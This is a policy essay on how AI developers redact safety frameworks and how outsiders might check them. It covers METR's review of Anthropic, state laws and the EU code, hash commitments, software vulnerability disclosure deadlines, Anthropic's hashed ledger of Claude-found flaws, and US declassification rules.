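METR takes no payment from the companies for this work. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably do without any one company's free usage, but it still needs access. Anthropic invited METR in and could decline its requests, and a reviewer that wants to come back next year has a motive to be gentle. The October review is decent evidence that METR resisted that motive, and Anthropic allowed its publication without cuts. Anthropic also presumably chose to leave the private wording about the factor of 2 in METR's work. But this good conduct was voluntary, and the incentive to withhold information will be strongest when that information is most damaging.

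Each outsider who reads the full text also adds a place from which the secrets could leak. Attackers stole an access key from METR in 2026 and, in a later incident, systematically probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. A company that hears of such incidents may still share less next time.

Outside readers are less able to check whether a criterion was fixed in advance. METR first saw the pilot report as a draft, after Anthropic had done its tests, and Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between one risk report and the next. Anthropic may have had excellent reasons for the update, including METR's own criticism. But a reader who comes in after the tests can only ask when the company chose a rule, and will usually have to accept its answer.

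Anthropic could easily add a cryptographic commitment to its redacted reports. It could hash each redacted passage with its own salt and publish the hashes in place of the text, and METR could confirm that they match the passages it read. If Anthropic later released a passage, anyone could check that it was the one METR had read. However, the redaction statements set no date for such a release, and nobody is currently required to review the redactions later. The concern about accelerating competitors should fade as they catch up, so evidence about the pace of research in 2026 could probably be released without harm within a few years.

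The remaining option is a reader that doesn't need the company's invitation, such as a legislature. On November 27, 2026, a UK parliamentary committee sent a letter asking for the unredacted report. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators have less technical skill than METR and a poorer reputation for keeping secrets, but they don't depend on the company's goodwill for their position, and they could hire experts to read for them. A second reading would also let the public compare METR's judgement with somebody else's, which it can't do now. This would work only if the company still had the original text, so a legal duty to keep unredacted versions matters.

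## Laws that let AI developers redact what they publish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules, lets them redact parts of the text, and requires them to keep the original. The European Union has a voluntary code under which a regulator receives the full text and the public gets a summary. METR could read Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic invited it, but these arrangements give some outsiders access without an invitation. None of the four sets a release date for redacted text or requires proof that the text a developer keeps is the one it was using at the time.

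The state laws share most of their definitions. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

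### California

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law (full text in *California SB 53*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

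The developer decides which redactions are necessary, because the act gives no official a right to demand the unredacted text. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that publishes a non-compliant document, makes a misleading statement about its framework or fails to follow it. A lawsuit would presumably reveal the redacted passages, but the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class. A late change to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

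An employee is the person most likely to reveal a hidden breach. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and these staff are the most likely to know the real threshold. Another late change excluded contractors, so an outside tester who noticed the same breach would be less protected.

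A developer may not need to redact its threshold. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds, and a company could arguably satisfy that by explaining who sets them and how often they are reviewed. It would then not have to justify leaving out the number, because the number was never in the document. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments in an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded one. The enacted law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results.

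### New York

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same grounds for redaction as California's law, the same duty to describe and justify redactions, and the same five-year retention period. It also gives no official a right to the unredacted framework. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, which makes a framework without numbers harder to defend.

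The version the legislature originally passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much stronger. It would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol, with records and dates of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could have asked to see the protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

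The final version omits all of this. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

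The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. New York could therefore tighten its rules on redacted text by regulation, without a new law.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish a framework and, every year, hire an auditor, so no auditor has yet reviewed anything under the act.

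The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all the documents the developer published under the act. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

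The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer to follow its framework and to make only necessary redactions. The auditor should therefore be able to say whether the developer applied a hidden threshold as written, and could report that a particular redaction was unnecessary. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible, so a company could pass its audit with a framework that allows too much risk.

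Under the Illinois act, the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer again makes the redactions, on the same grounds. The act does not give auditors the right, which METR had for its latest review of Anthropic, to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on what the company had removed.

State officials also get only the redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. The act still exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently thought officials might sometimes obtain one. The penalties match New York's, and failing to have an audit is a violation.

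### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest in having companies disclose hidden criteria to a public authority. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this by other means. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

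A signatory's framework must describe and justify the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access within five business days of approval. The office should therefore have a company's first framework about a week before release. Every later version needs a number, a date and an explanation of how and why the text changed.

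The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, also requires the company to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, how the company scored the tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable. This lets the AI Office judge whether a criterion was adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

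The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike the American laws, the code doesn't require them to mark or justify what they remove.

Europe's arrangement depends on how well the AI Office reviews what it receives. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter worried that the office lacked the capacity to keep up with frontier AI, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to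 bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### One threshold under four regimes

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a company approves a framework that requires stronger safeguards for any model that answers at least 60% of a private set of virology questions correctly. The company publishes the framework with the 60% figure redacted. On March 20 it releases a model that scored 57%.

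In California and New York, readers see a gap where the figure would be, and perhaps a note that the figure could help someone misuse the model. No outsider has a right to see it. If the five-year retention period starts at publication, the company can delete the figure in March 2033.

In Illinois, the auditor sees the number at the next annual audit, possibly in a locked room and without taking notes. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If it withdraws its last such model in 2031, it must keep the report until 2036, three years after it may delete the passage that the auditor checked.

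A company that has signed the European code would send the AI Office the number by March 8, but could leave it out of the public summary. The Attorney General of California has no stated right to see the number.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a right to see the 60% | None | None | Auditor | AI Office |
| When | Never | Never | Next annual audit | Within five business days of approval |
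| Developer must keep | Unredacted text, 5 years | Unredacted text, 5 years | Unredacted text, 5 years; audit report longer | Details of tests and safeguards, 10 years after release |
| Date for public release | None | None | None | None |
| Outside record of the original figure | None | None | None required | AI Office's copy |

The last row matters if there is a dispute. Suppose the company releases another model in 2029, which scores 63%, without adding safeguards. An employee complains, and in 2030 the Attorney General of California sues and obtains the retained framework, in which the threshold is now 65%. The company might have altered the file the week before. All three state laws require a company to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but if only a redacted number has changed, the new published version can look exactly like the old one.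 Even the stronger New York bill relied on the developer's own record of its revisions. The AI Office could settle the matter from its own copy, but confidentiality rules might prevent it from telling anyone in California.

### A commitment in place of the black bar

The company could supply the missing record by printing a cryptographic commitment in place of the redacted passage on the day it publishes the framework. In 2030, the version with 60% would match the hash, but not the one with 65%. The company could open the commitment privately to a court without making the threshold public.

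The hash should cover the document's title, the version number and the sentence around the redacted figure, since the company could otherwise claim later that a bare "60%" referred to a different test. Each redacted passage needs its own salt so that the company can reveal one without exposing the rest. The company can't easily prepare a hundred commitments and open the convenient one, because the published framework has only one hash in place of each redaction.

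A further rule should require the company to reprint the old hash if a redacted passage stays the same from one version to the next. Readers could then see that a hidden threshold had changed, and ask for the justification that the law already requires, long before either number is disclosed.

Hashing the redactions takes almost no computing or storage. A company that published 20 documents a year with 50 redactions in each would need 1,000 hashes and 1,000 salts, which take up 64 kilobytes at 32 bytes apiece. Most of the work is clerical. Someone has to store the exact text and its salt safely for years and have an independent service timestamp the document, which would probably take a few days of staff time a year. The law would also need to treat a lost salt as a failure to retain the text, or losing it would become the easiest way to avoid having a redaction checked.

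A commitment can't show that staff used the hidden number. A company might hash a framework that specifies 60% but tell its testers to use 65%. If the law treated the committed text as the official framework, that instruction would be a violation, and an Illinois auditor could look for it. The auditor could also check the hashes against the full text. New York's new office looks like the easiest place to start, because its rule-making power seems broad enough to cover such a requirement.

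### A release date or an outside judge

Developers have a reasonable case for broad redaction. Nobody can withdraw a hazardous passage once it is public, and the company that ran the tests often understands the hazard best. Copies held by officials can leak too. California's legislature accepted similar reasoning for reports of safety incidents and of risks from internal use, which it exempted from public-records requests. However, neither that exemption nor New York's mentions frameworks. If officials in either state obtained an unredacted framework, the developer would have to rely on more general protections, such as those for trade secrets. Legislators could exempt frameworks with one sentence, as Illinois did for audit reports.

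Companies also want the same rules in every state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework common to the three states as the foundation for a de facto national standard. A single state that demanded full texts would depart from that framework, but the wish for uniform rules is mainly an argument for giving all the states the same right of access.

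A more serious worry about compulsory release is that companies would write less down. A developer that expects its threshold to become public in 2033 might describe only a process in its framework and put the number in an internal memo. The state laws already allow this. To prevent it, they would have to require measurable thresholds in the framework itself, as the European code does.

The case for an outside judge is that a company benefits from redacting too much of its own safety rules. Allowing only "necessary" redactions limits the company only if somebody else can read the redacted passage and disagree. This matters most for trade secrets, where the company's interest and the public's are most likely to conflict. The Illinois auditor partly addresses the problem, but the developer chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and redacts the report. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion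 draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that do these audits. That would make auditors less dependent on the companies that hire them, but it wouldn't by itself give the public the redacted text.

A release date addresses a different weakness, which is that a good reason for secrecy in 2028 may no longer apply in 2033. The pass mark for a five-year-old model will probably be of little use to competitors. The test questions may still be dangerous, so a date would need exceptions, and someone other than the company should decide on them. Governments set such dates even for state secrets. For AI frameworks, the natural date is the end of the five-year retention period, when the company could otherwise delete the only full copy.

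## Deadlines for disclosing software flaws and Anthropic's ledger of hashed findings

Software security teams have set release dates for dangerous secrets since at least 2000. In what is usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds an exploitable flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes the details whether or not a repair exists. Unlike the laws on AI frameworks, this practice sets a date on which secrecy ends. Since May 2026, Anthropic has combined it with cryptographic commitments by publishing a hash of each flaw its models find well before publishing the flaw.

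### The deadlines

CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports between researchers and software makers, announced its deadline in October 2000 and still uses it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the software's maker, or vendor, even if no patch (a repair that users can install) exists. A vendor therefore can't delay publication by ignoring the message. CERT/CC will negotiate over timing, and may also publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established standard.

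Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. Its *90+30 policy* delays publication until 30 days after a patch, so that users can install the patch before attackers read the details. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes that day. A vendor that will have a patch ready by day 104 can ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor has only 7 days, with a grace period of 3.

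If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report as an ordinary bug without waiting for the deadline. Further extensions are rare. Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, still updated) reports 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that stayed secret for 216 days.

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report's existence within about a week of sending it. The team names the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a chip maker may have fixed its driver while phone makers have not yet passed the fix to their customers. The announcement also means that nobody can quietly drop a report, because outsiders know that it exists and when the secrecy is due to end.

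Vendors usually meet the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015, when grace periods began, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the two-week grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. The 238 are 80% of the 298 flaws that missed the 90-day mark, which suggests that vendors plan around the date.

The public list also shows which vendors miss the deadline. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed 57 resolved reports from that year, 54 resolved within 90 days and three within the grace period. Six more flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Pixel and Android products.

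### Whether deadlines expose users

For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose a flaw. The argument for this over a fixed deadline is that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers and leaves users with no defence, and that only the vendor knows how long a safe repair takes. But many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so users were exposed even while the reports stayed secret.

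Project Zero replies that its deadlines have had a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. It publishes few unpatched flaws, and each is usually only one part of a working attack. An attacker skilled enough to build the rest could generally have managed without the report, and a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. In the longer run, vendors get faster, with one responding 40% faster over seven years and another releasing security updates twice as often.

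The figures on meeting deadlines are good evidence that vendors respond to deadlines. The claim about attackers is weaker, because it comes from the team that sets the deadlines and assumes that turning a report into an attack takes a lot of skilled work. AI has made that work easier. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie note that the model turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. This ability makes it more dangerous to publish an unpatched flaw, but the same tools help attackers find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users for less time.

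Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadline, which is currently 90 days. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the deadline for reports sent from January 1, 2027 will be 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

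### How the ledger works

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but it could describe very few of them because most had no patch. Outsiders therefore had little way to check the number, and Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

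The disclosure ledger, which Anthropic opened on May 22, 2026, partly answers that complaint. It covers flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Each entry starts as a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding and a commitment date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the status, discovery date and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the hashed text so that anyone can check it against the hash.

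According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629. On the dashboard, "disclosed" means that Anthropic has reported a finding privately. The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out this unusual meaning in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list.

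Project Zero's list is more useful in one respect, because it gives the day each deadline expires. The stages Anthropic describes include neither the date of the report to the maintainer nor the date the window will close, so an outsider can only estimate when Anthropic should open a sealed entry.

### Checking one entry

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* is the page for an opened finding about wolfSSL, a library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. A malformed security certificate could make wolfSSL read past the end of a block of memory, which might crash the program or leak nearby data. A reader can check the entry as follows:

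1. Download the file preimage.json from the finding's page. It contains the identifier, the project, a title, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and Claude's severity rating.
2. Compute the file's SHA-3-512 hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json`. Text copied from the web page would give a different answer, because the page adds line breaks and spaces. The hashed version has its fields in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies.
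3. Compare the result with the hash on the page, which has 128 characters and begins f35e4f41.
4. Look for the same hash in a copy of the ledger that somebody saved before August 17, the day on which Anthropic says it revealed the finding.

The first three steps show that the text matches the hash, but the company could have produced both at the time of the reveal. Only the fourth step shows that the text existed earlier.

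If the hashes match, Anthropic has not rewritten its claim. The sealed text rates the flaw as high in severity. The outside firm later agreed, but wolfSSL's maintainers rated it low. Because the hash fixes the original text, Anthropic cannot now claim that Claude rated the flaw low from the start.

Some fields are empty, including those for the exact version of the code and the file that demonstrates the attack, so the hash doesn't prove that Anthropic had a working demonstration when it made the commitment. Another entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, has even more empty fields. Its page carries a long analysis of a way to forge signatures and describes the repair, but the description, location and technical details are all blank in the hashed text. Apart from dates and labels, the commitment covers only a short title, the type of flaw and its severity. A reader who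 saw the hashes match could easily assume that the commitment covered the whole analysis.

A third entry, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, cannot be checked at all because Anthropic withholds the hashed text. Anthropic has revealed the flaw, but the text also mentions other findings that are still secret. A developer that hashes a safety criterion should avoid this problem by putting references to other secret tests in a separate passage with its own hash.

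The ledger's format also has no field for a salt. Omitting one is probably safe for flaws, because the secret identifier makes the hashed text harder to guess and most descriptions are long, but it would not be safe for a text as short as "threshold = 60%".

### Dates that only Anthropic can vouch for

Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. In the ledger's first version, in May, Anthropic (2026) said that the hashes could be used to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In the November version, it says only that readers can check the published details against the hashes, which is accurate.

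In the wolfSSL case, Anthropic reported the flaw on March 26 and opened the ledger to the public on May 22. It dates its commitment May 17. The maintainers released their patch on June 24, 90 days after the report. If the hash was on the ledger at launch and an outsider saved a copy, that copy proves that Anthropic had the text 33 days before the patch. The public has to trust Anthropic's records for anything earlier. Another entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, has a reveal date of May 20, two days before the ledger became public, so no outsider could have seen the hash while the finding was secret.

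The dates matter when two parties find the same flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may have found them before they were patched, or the patches may already have been public. Anthropic's own files can't prove that Claude found a flaw first, but an independent timestamp made before the patch would. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also objected that the reveal dates were misleading, because Anthropic had by then updated the ledger only twice, in bulk.

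Each snapshot of the ledger includes a checksum, which is a hash of all its data. Outsiders can use these checksums to detect later changes only if someone outside Anthropic has kept the old ones. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt about later changes by sending each checksum to an independent timestamping service. This would take one submission per update, regardless of the number of findings in it.

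### Commitments that nobody opens

Anthropic can withdraw a commitment, but the hash and its date stay on the ledger with a mark beside them. Reasons for withdrawal include a mistaken finding, a flaw that somebody else had already reported, and an edit to the text, which produces a new hash and entry. If Anthropic finds that two entries describe the same flaw, it marks one as a duplicate. By November, it had withdrawn 419 entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates, together 28% of the ledger.

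Keeping these entries visible is good practice, because a company that deleted its failures would look more accurate than it was. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public never learns what the entry contained. This does little harm for software flaws, because models that scan the same code repeatedly will find the same bug more than once, and the surviving entry should eventually reveal it.

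Applied to safety criteria, the same rule would let a developer commit to several thresholds, open only the convenient one, and withdraw the rest as superseded drafts. A few withdrawals would not stand out in a ledger where more than a quarter of the entries are inactive. A ledger of criteria should therefore require the developer to open withdrawn entries on the same date as the others, or at least to show them to an auditor.

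### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck has followed the ledger since its launch. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, reported in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being opened and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He called those 168 the real test of whether Anthropic would keep to its policy.

Anthropic does not seem to have applied the deadline strictly. It had reported 1,596 findings by May 22, so the 90-day deadline had passed for all of them by August 20. In early September, it knew of 421 patches and had withdrawn 247 entries or marked them as duplicates. Even if all of these belonged to the early group, 928 findings would have been overdue with no known patch. Some were probably false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without outside review, at the maintainers' request. But a strict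 deadline would still have required it to publish hundreds of unpatched flaws, and Garrity, who was examining the ledger that week, mentions no such disclosures.

Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once might well have done serious harm. Project Zero's argument for deadlines depends on few flaws being published without a patch, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 in total. When AI reports flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, the threat to publish is either dangerous to carry out or not credible.

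VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was harsher, counting just 217 fixed flaws among the 37,966 candidates and only 15 new fixes since September. Cornelißen's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct but misleading. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, up from 421 in September. Maintainers had therefore patched about 208 more flaws in two months, not 15.

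Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which could explain why some patched flaws did not yet count as fixed in the ledger. But at least 204 of them appear to have had a patch by early September, at least 55 days before the November update. Unless Anthropic has since reclassified many of them, the ledger was far behind in recording fixes.

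VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%, because the rate rose while withdrawals and duplicates increased. The rate is the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that those firms confirmed as real. Anthropic says this includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The figure is consistent with the ledger, but it covers only 17% of the candidates, and 63% of the reports that reached maintainers were sent without the firms' review.

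Maintainers have had worse results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had analysed 34 of them by November 6. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Cornelißen adds that curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many arrive from all sources. Keeping those flaws secret takes more work than the maintainers think it is worth.

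The same gap appears in the severity ratings. Among 1,868 findings that outside firms reviewed, Claude rated 77% as critical or high and the firms 76%. In September, Garrity found that among the findings maintainers had also rated, Claude had called 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project. Still, the reviewers Anthropic engaged gave ratings much closer to Claude's than the maintainers did, and a finding's hash can be valid whether or not its severity rating is right.

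Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when he published, but it had answered some of the points elsewhere. It attributes a fall in three of its November totals mainly to duplicates that it had stopped counting, and in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) it says that it lacks the staff to check everything its models find. Both critics have commercial interests, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service. The ledger gave them figures to dispute, which nobody outside Anthropic had in April.

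### From flaws to criteria

An outside party can confirm a software flaw. wolfSSL's maintainers could examine the bug, disagree about its severity and repair it without relying on Anthropic for access to their code. No equally independent party can check a developer's secret threshold for dangerous virology skills. Readers such as METR and the Illinois auditors come closest, but the developer invites or hires them.

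A patch also ends most of the danger from a software flaw, at least for users who install it. A hazardous test question stays dangerous, because a laboratory method that works today will still work in ten years. Disclosing an old pass mark is much less dangerous, so a disclosure rule should set an early date for the pass mark and scoring method and a later date, open to review, for the questions.

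Project Zero's incentives also differ from an AI developer's. It wants to publish the flaws it finds, and its deadline puts pressure on the vendor, whereas a developer may benefit from keeping its own secret. Anthropic's ledger falls between the two, since the company sets its own deadlines and nothing happens if it misses them. A regulator or another outside body should therefore hold a copy of a secret safety criterion and have the power to publish it.

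The window should start when the developer approves the criterion, even if the model comes out much later. On that day the developer would publish a hash, and within a week a notice like Project Zero's, naming the model, the type of hazard and the latest date for publication. Several events could then end the window:

| Event | What it could release | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
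| The developer replaces the criterion | The old threshold and scoring method | Call every change a minor amendment |
| The developer retires the model | Thresholds and detailed results for that model | Keep the model running for a few customers |
| A new defence comes into use, such as better screening of DNA orders | Questions about the threat that the defence blocks | Insist that the defence is incomplete |
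| Others publish the same information | The matching passages | Deny that the match is close enough |
| A serious incident suggests that the criterion failed | The full text, to a regulator within days | Delay calling the event an incident |
| A fixed date arrives | Everything left, unless an outside reviewer objects | Ask for one extension after another |

Replacement is the best trigger for disclosing most thresholds, because the old number is no longer in use. Publishing it can still reveal roughly where the new one lies, for example if a developer moves its threshold from 60% to 62%, so a delay may be sensible where that matters. Retirement of the model is a worse trigger, because a company can postpone it indefinitely. It also means little for a model whose weights are public, since other people will keep running their copies.

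The fixed date is necessary because the developer controls or can dispute most of the other events. Publication has to be tolerable on that date, or the developer will get the kind of exception that Anthropic seems to have given itself for its overdue flaws. Five years would match the retention period in the American state laws and is far shorter than the decades governments allow for state secrets.

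The company that approved a 60% threshold on March 1, 2028 would publish the hash that day and the notice by March 8. If it replaced the threshold on June 1, 2029, it would disclose the old one 90 days later, on August 30. If it had neither replaced the threshold nor retired the model by March 1, 2033, the outside body would publish the number that day, and a reviewer would decide which of the virology questions had to stay secret.

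## Automatic declassification of government secrets

The US government also sets release dates for its secrets, but they can be decades away. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who classifies information must name a date or event that will end its secrecy. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency has obtained an exemption. These rules now apply to an AI criterion, a classified test of how well AI models can hack. President Donald Trump ordered the test in June 2026, and his order gives no release date for it.

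The 2009 order is still in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, was still issuing guidance under it (ISOO, 2026). The National Security Council began an overhaul in 2022, but this led to no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

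### The date on the document

Only the President, the Vice President and officials with delegated authority can make the original decision to classify information. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and they must not classify information if they significantly doubt the need for secrecy. The order also forbids them to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

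The classifying official then chooses when the secrecy ends. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Only the identity of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be given a longer period from the start. The document must state the date or event, the reason for secrecy and who made the decision.

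The 25-year rule applies to records that are still secret after that. It declassifies them on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. For records from 2001, that date is December 31, 2026. The *CY2025 Report to Congress* of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President, describes growing public attention to the records on the September 11 attacks. The board planned a public meeting about them.

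An agency can exempt specific information in nine categories, such as information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, impair US code-making and code-breaking, or reveal current weaknesses in national security systems. It has to apply to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year before the information would be declassified, explain the damage disclosure would do, and propose a new date or event for declassification. Exempted records normally open after 50 years. A second exemption can extend this to 75 years, and the panel can approve longer periods. In ISOO's list of August 2026, 32 agencies and military commands can exempt some information at 25 years, 28 can do so again at 50, and seven at 75. The seven include the National Security Agency (NSA).

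Agencies can also delay declassification by keeping related records together in one file block, because the 25 years then run from the newest record in the block. They can get up to five more years for material that is difficult to review, such as some recordings, and up to three more for records they had overlooked. Records without permanent historical value may never be opened, because they can stay classified until the agency destroys them.

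### Asking for an earlier release

Members of the public can request a "mandatory declassification review" of a particular document before its automatic declassification date, and the agency must release whatever no longer needs protection, unless another law allows it to withhold the text. Under the appeal rules that ISOO (2026) issued on August 17, a requester can go to the appeals panel if the agency issues a final refusal, gives no initial decision within a year, or leaves an internal appeal unanswered for 180 days.

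The panel's members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA joins when its information is at issue. All belong to the executive branch, and several represent agencies that keep many secrets. Even so, the panel can overrule an agency, which can then appeal only to the President. The intelligence agencies had a veto over the panel's decisions from 2003 until the 2009 order abolished it, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, noted at the time. Congress has the final say in some other declassification procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

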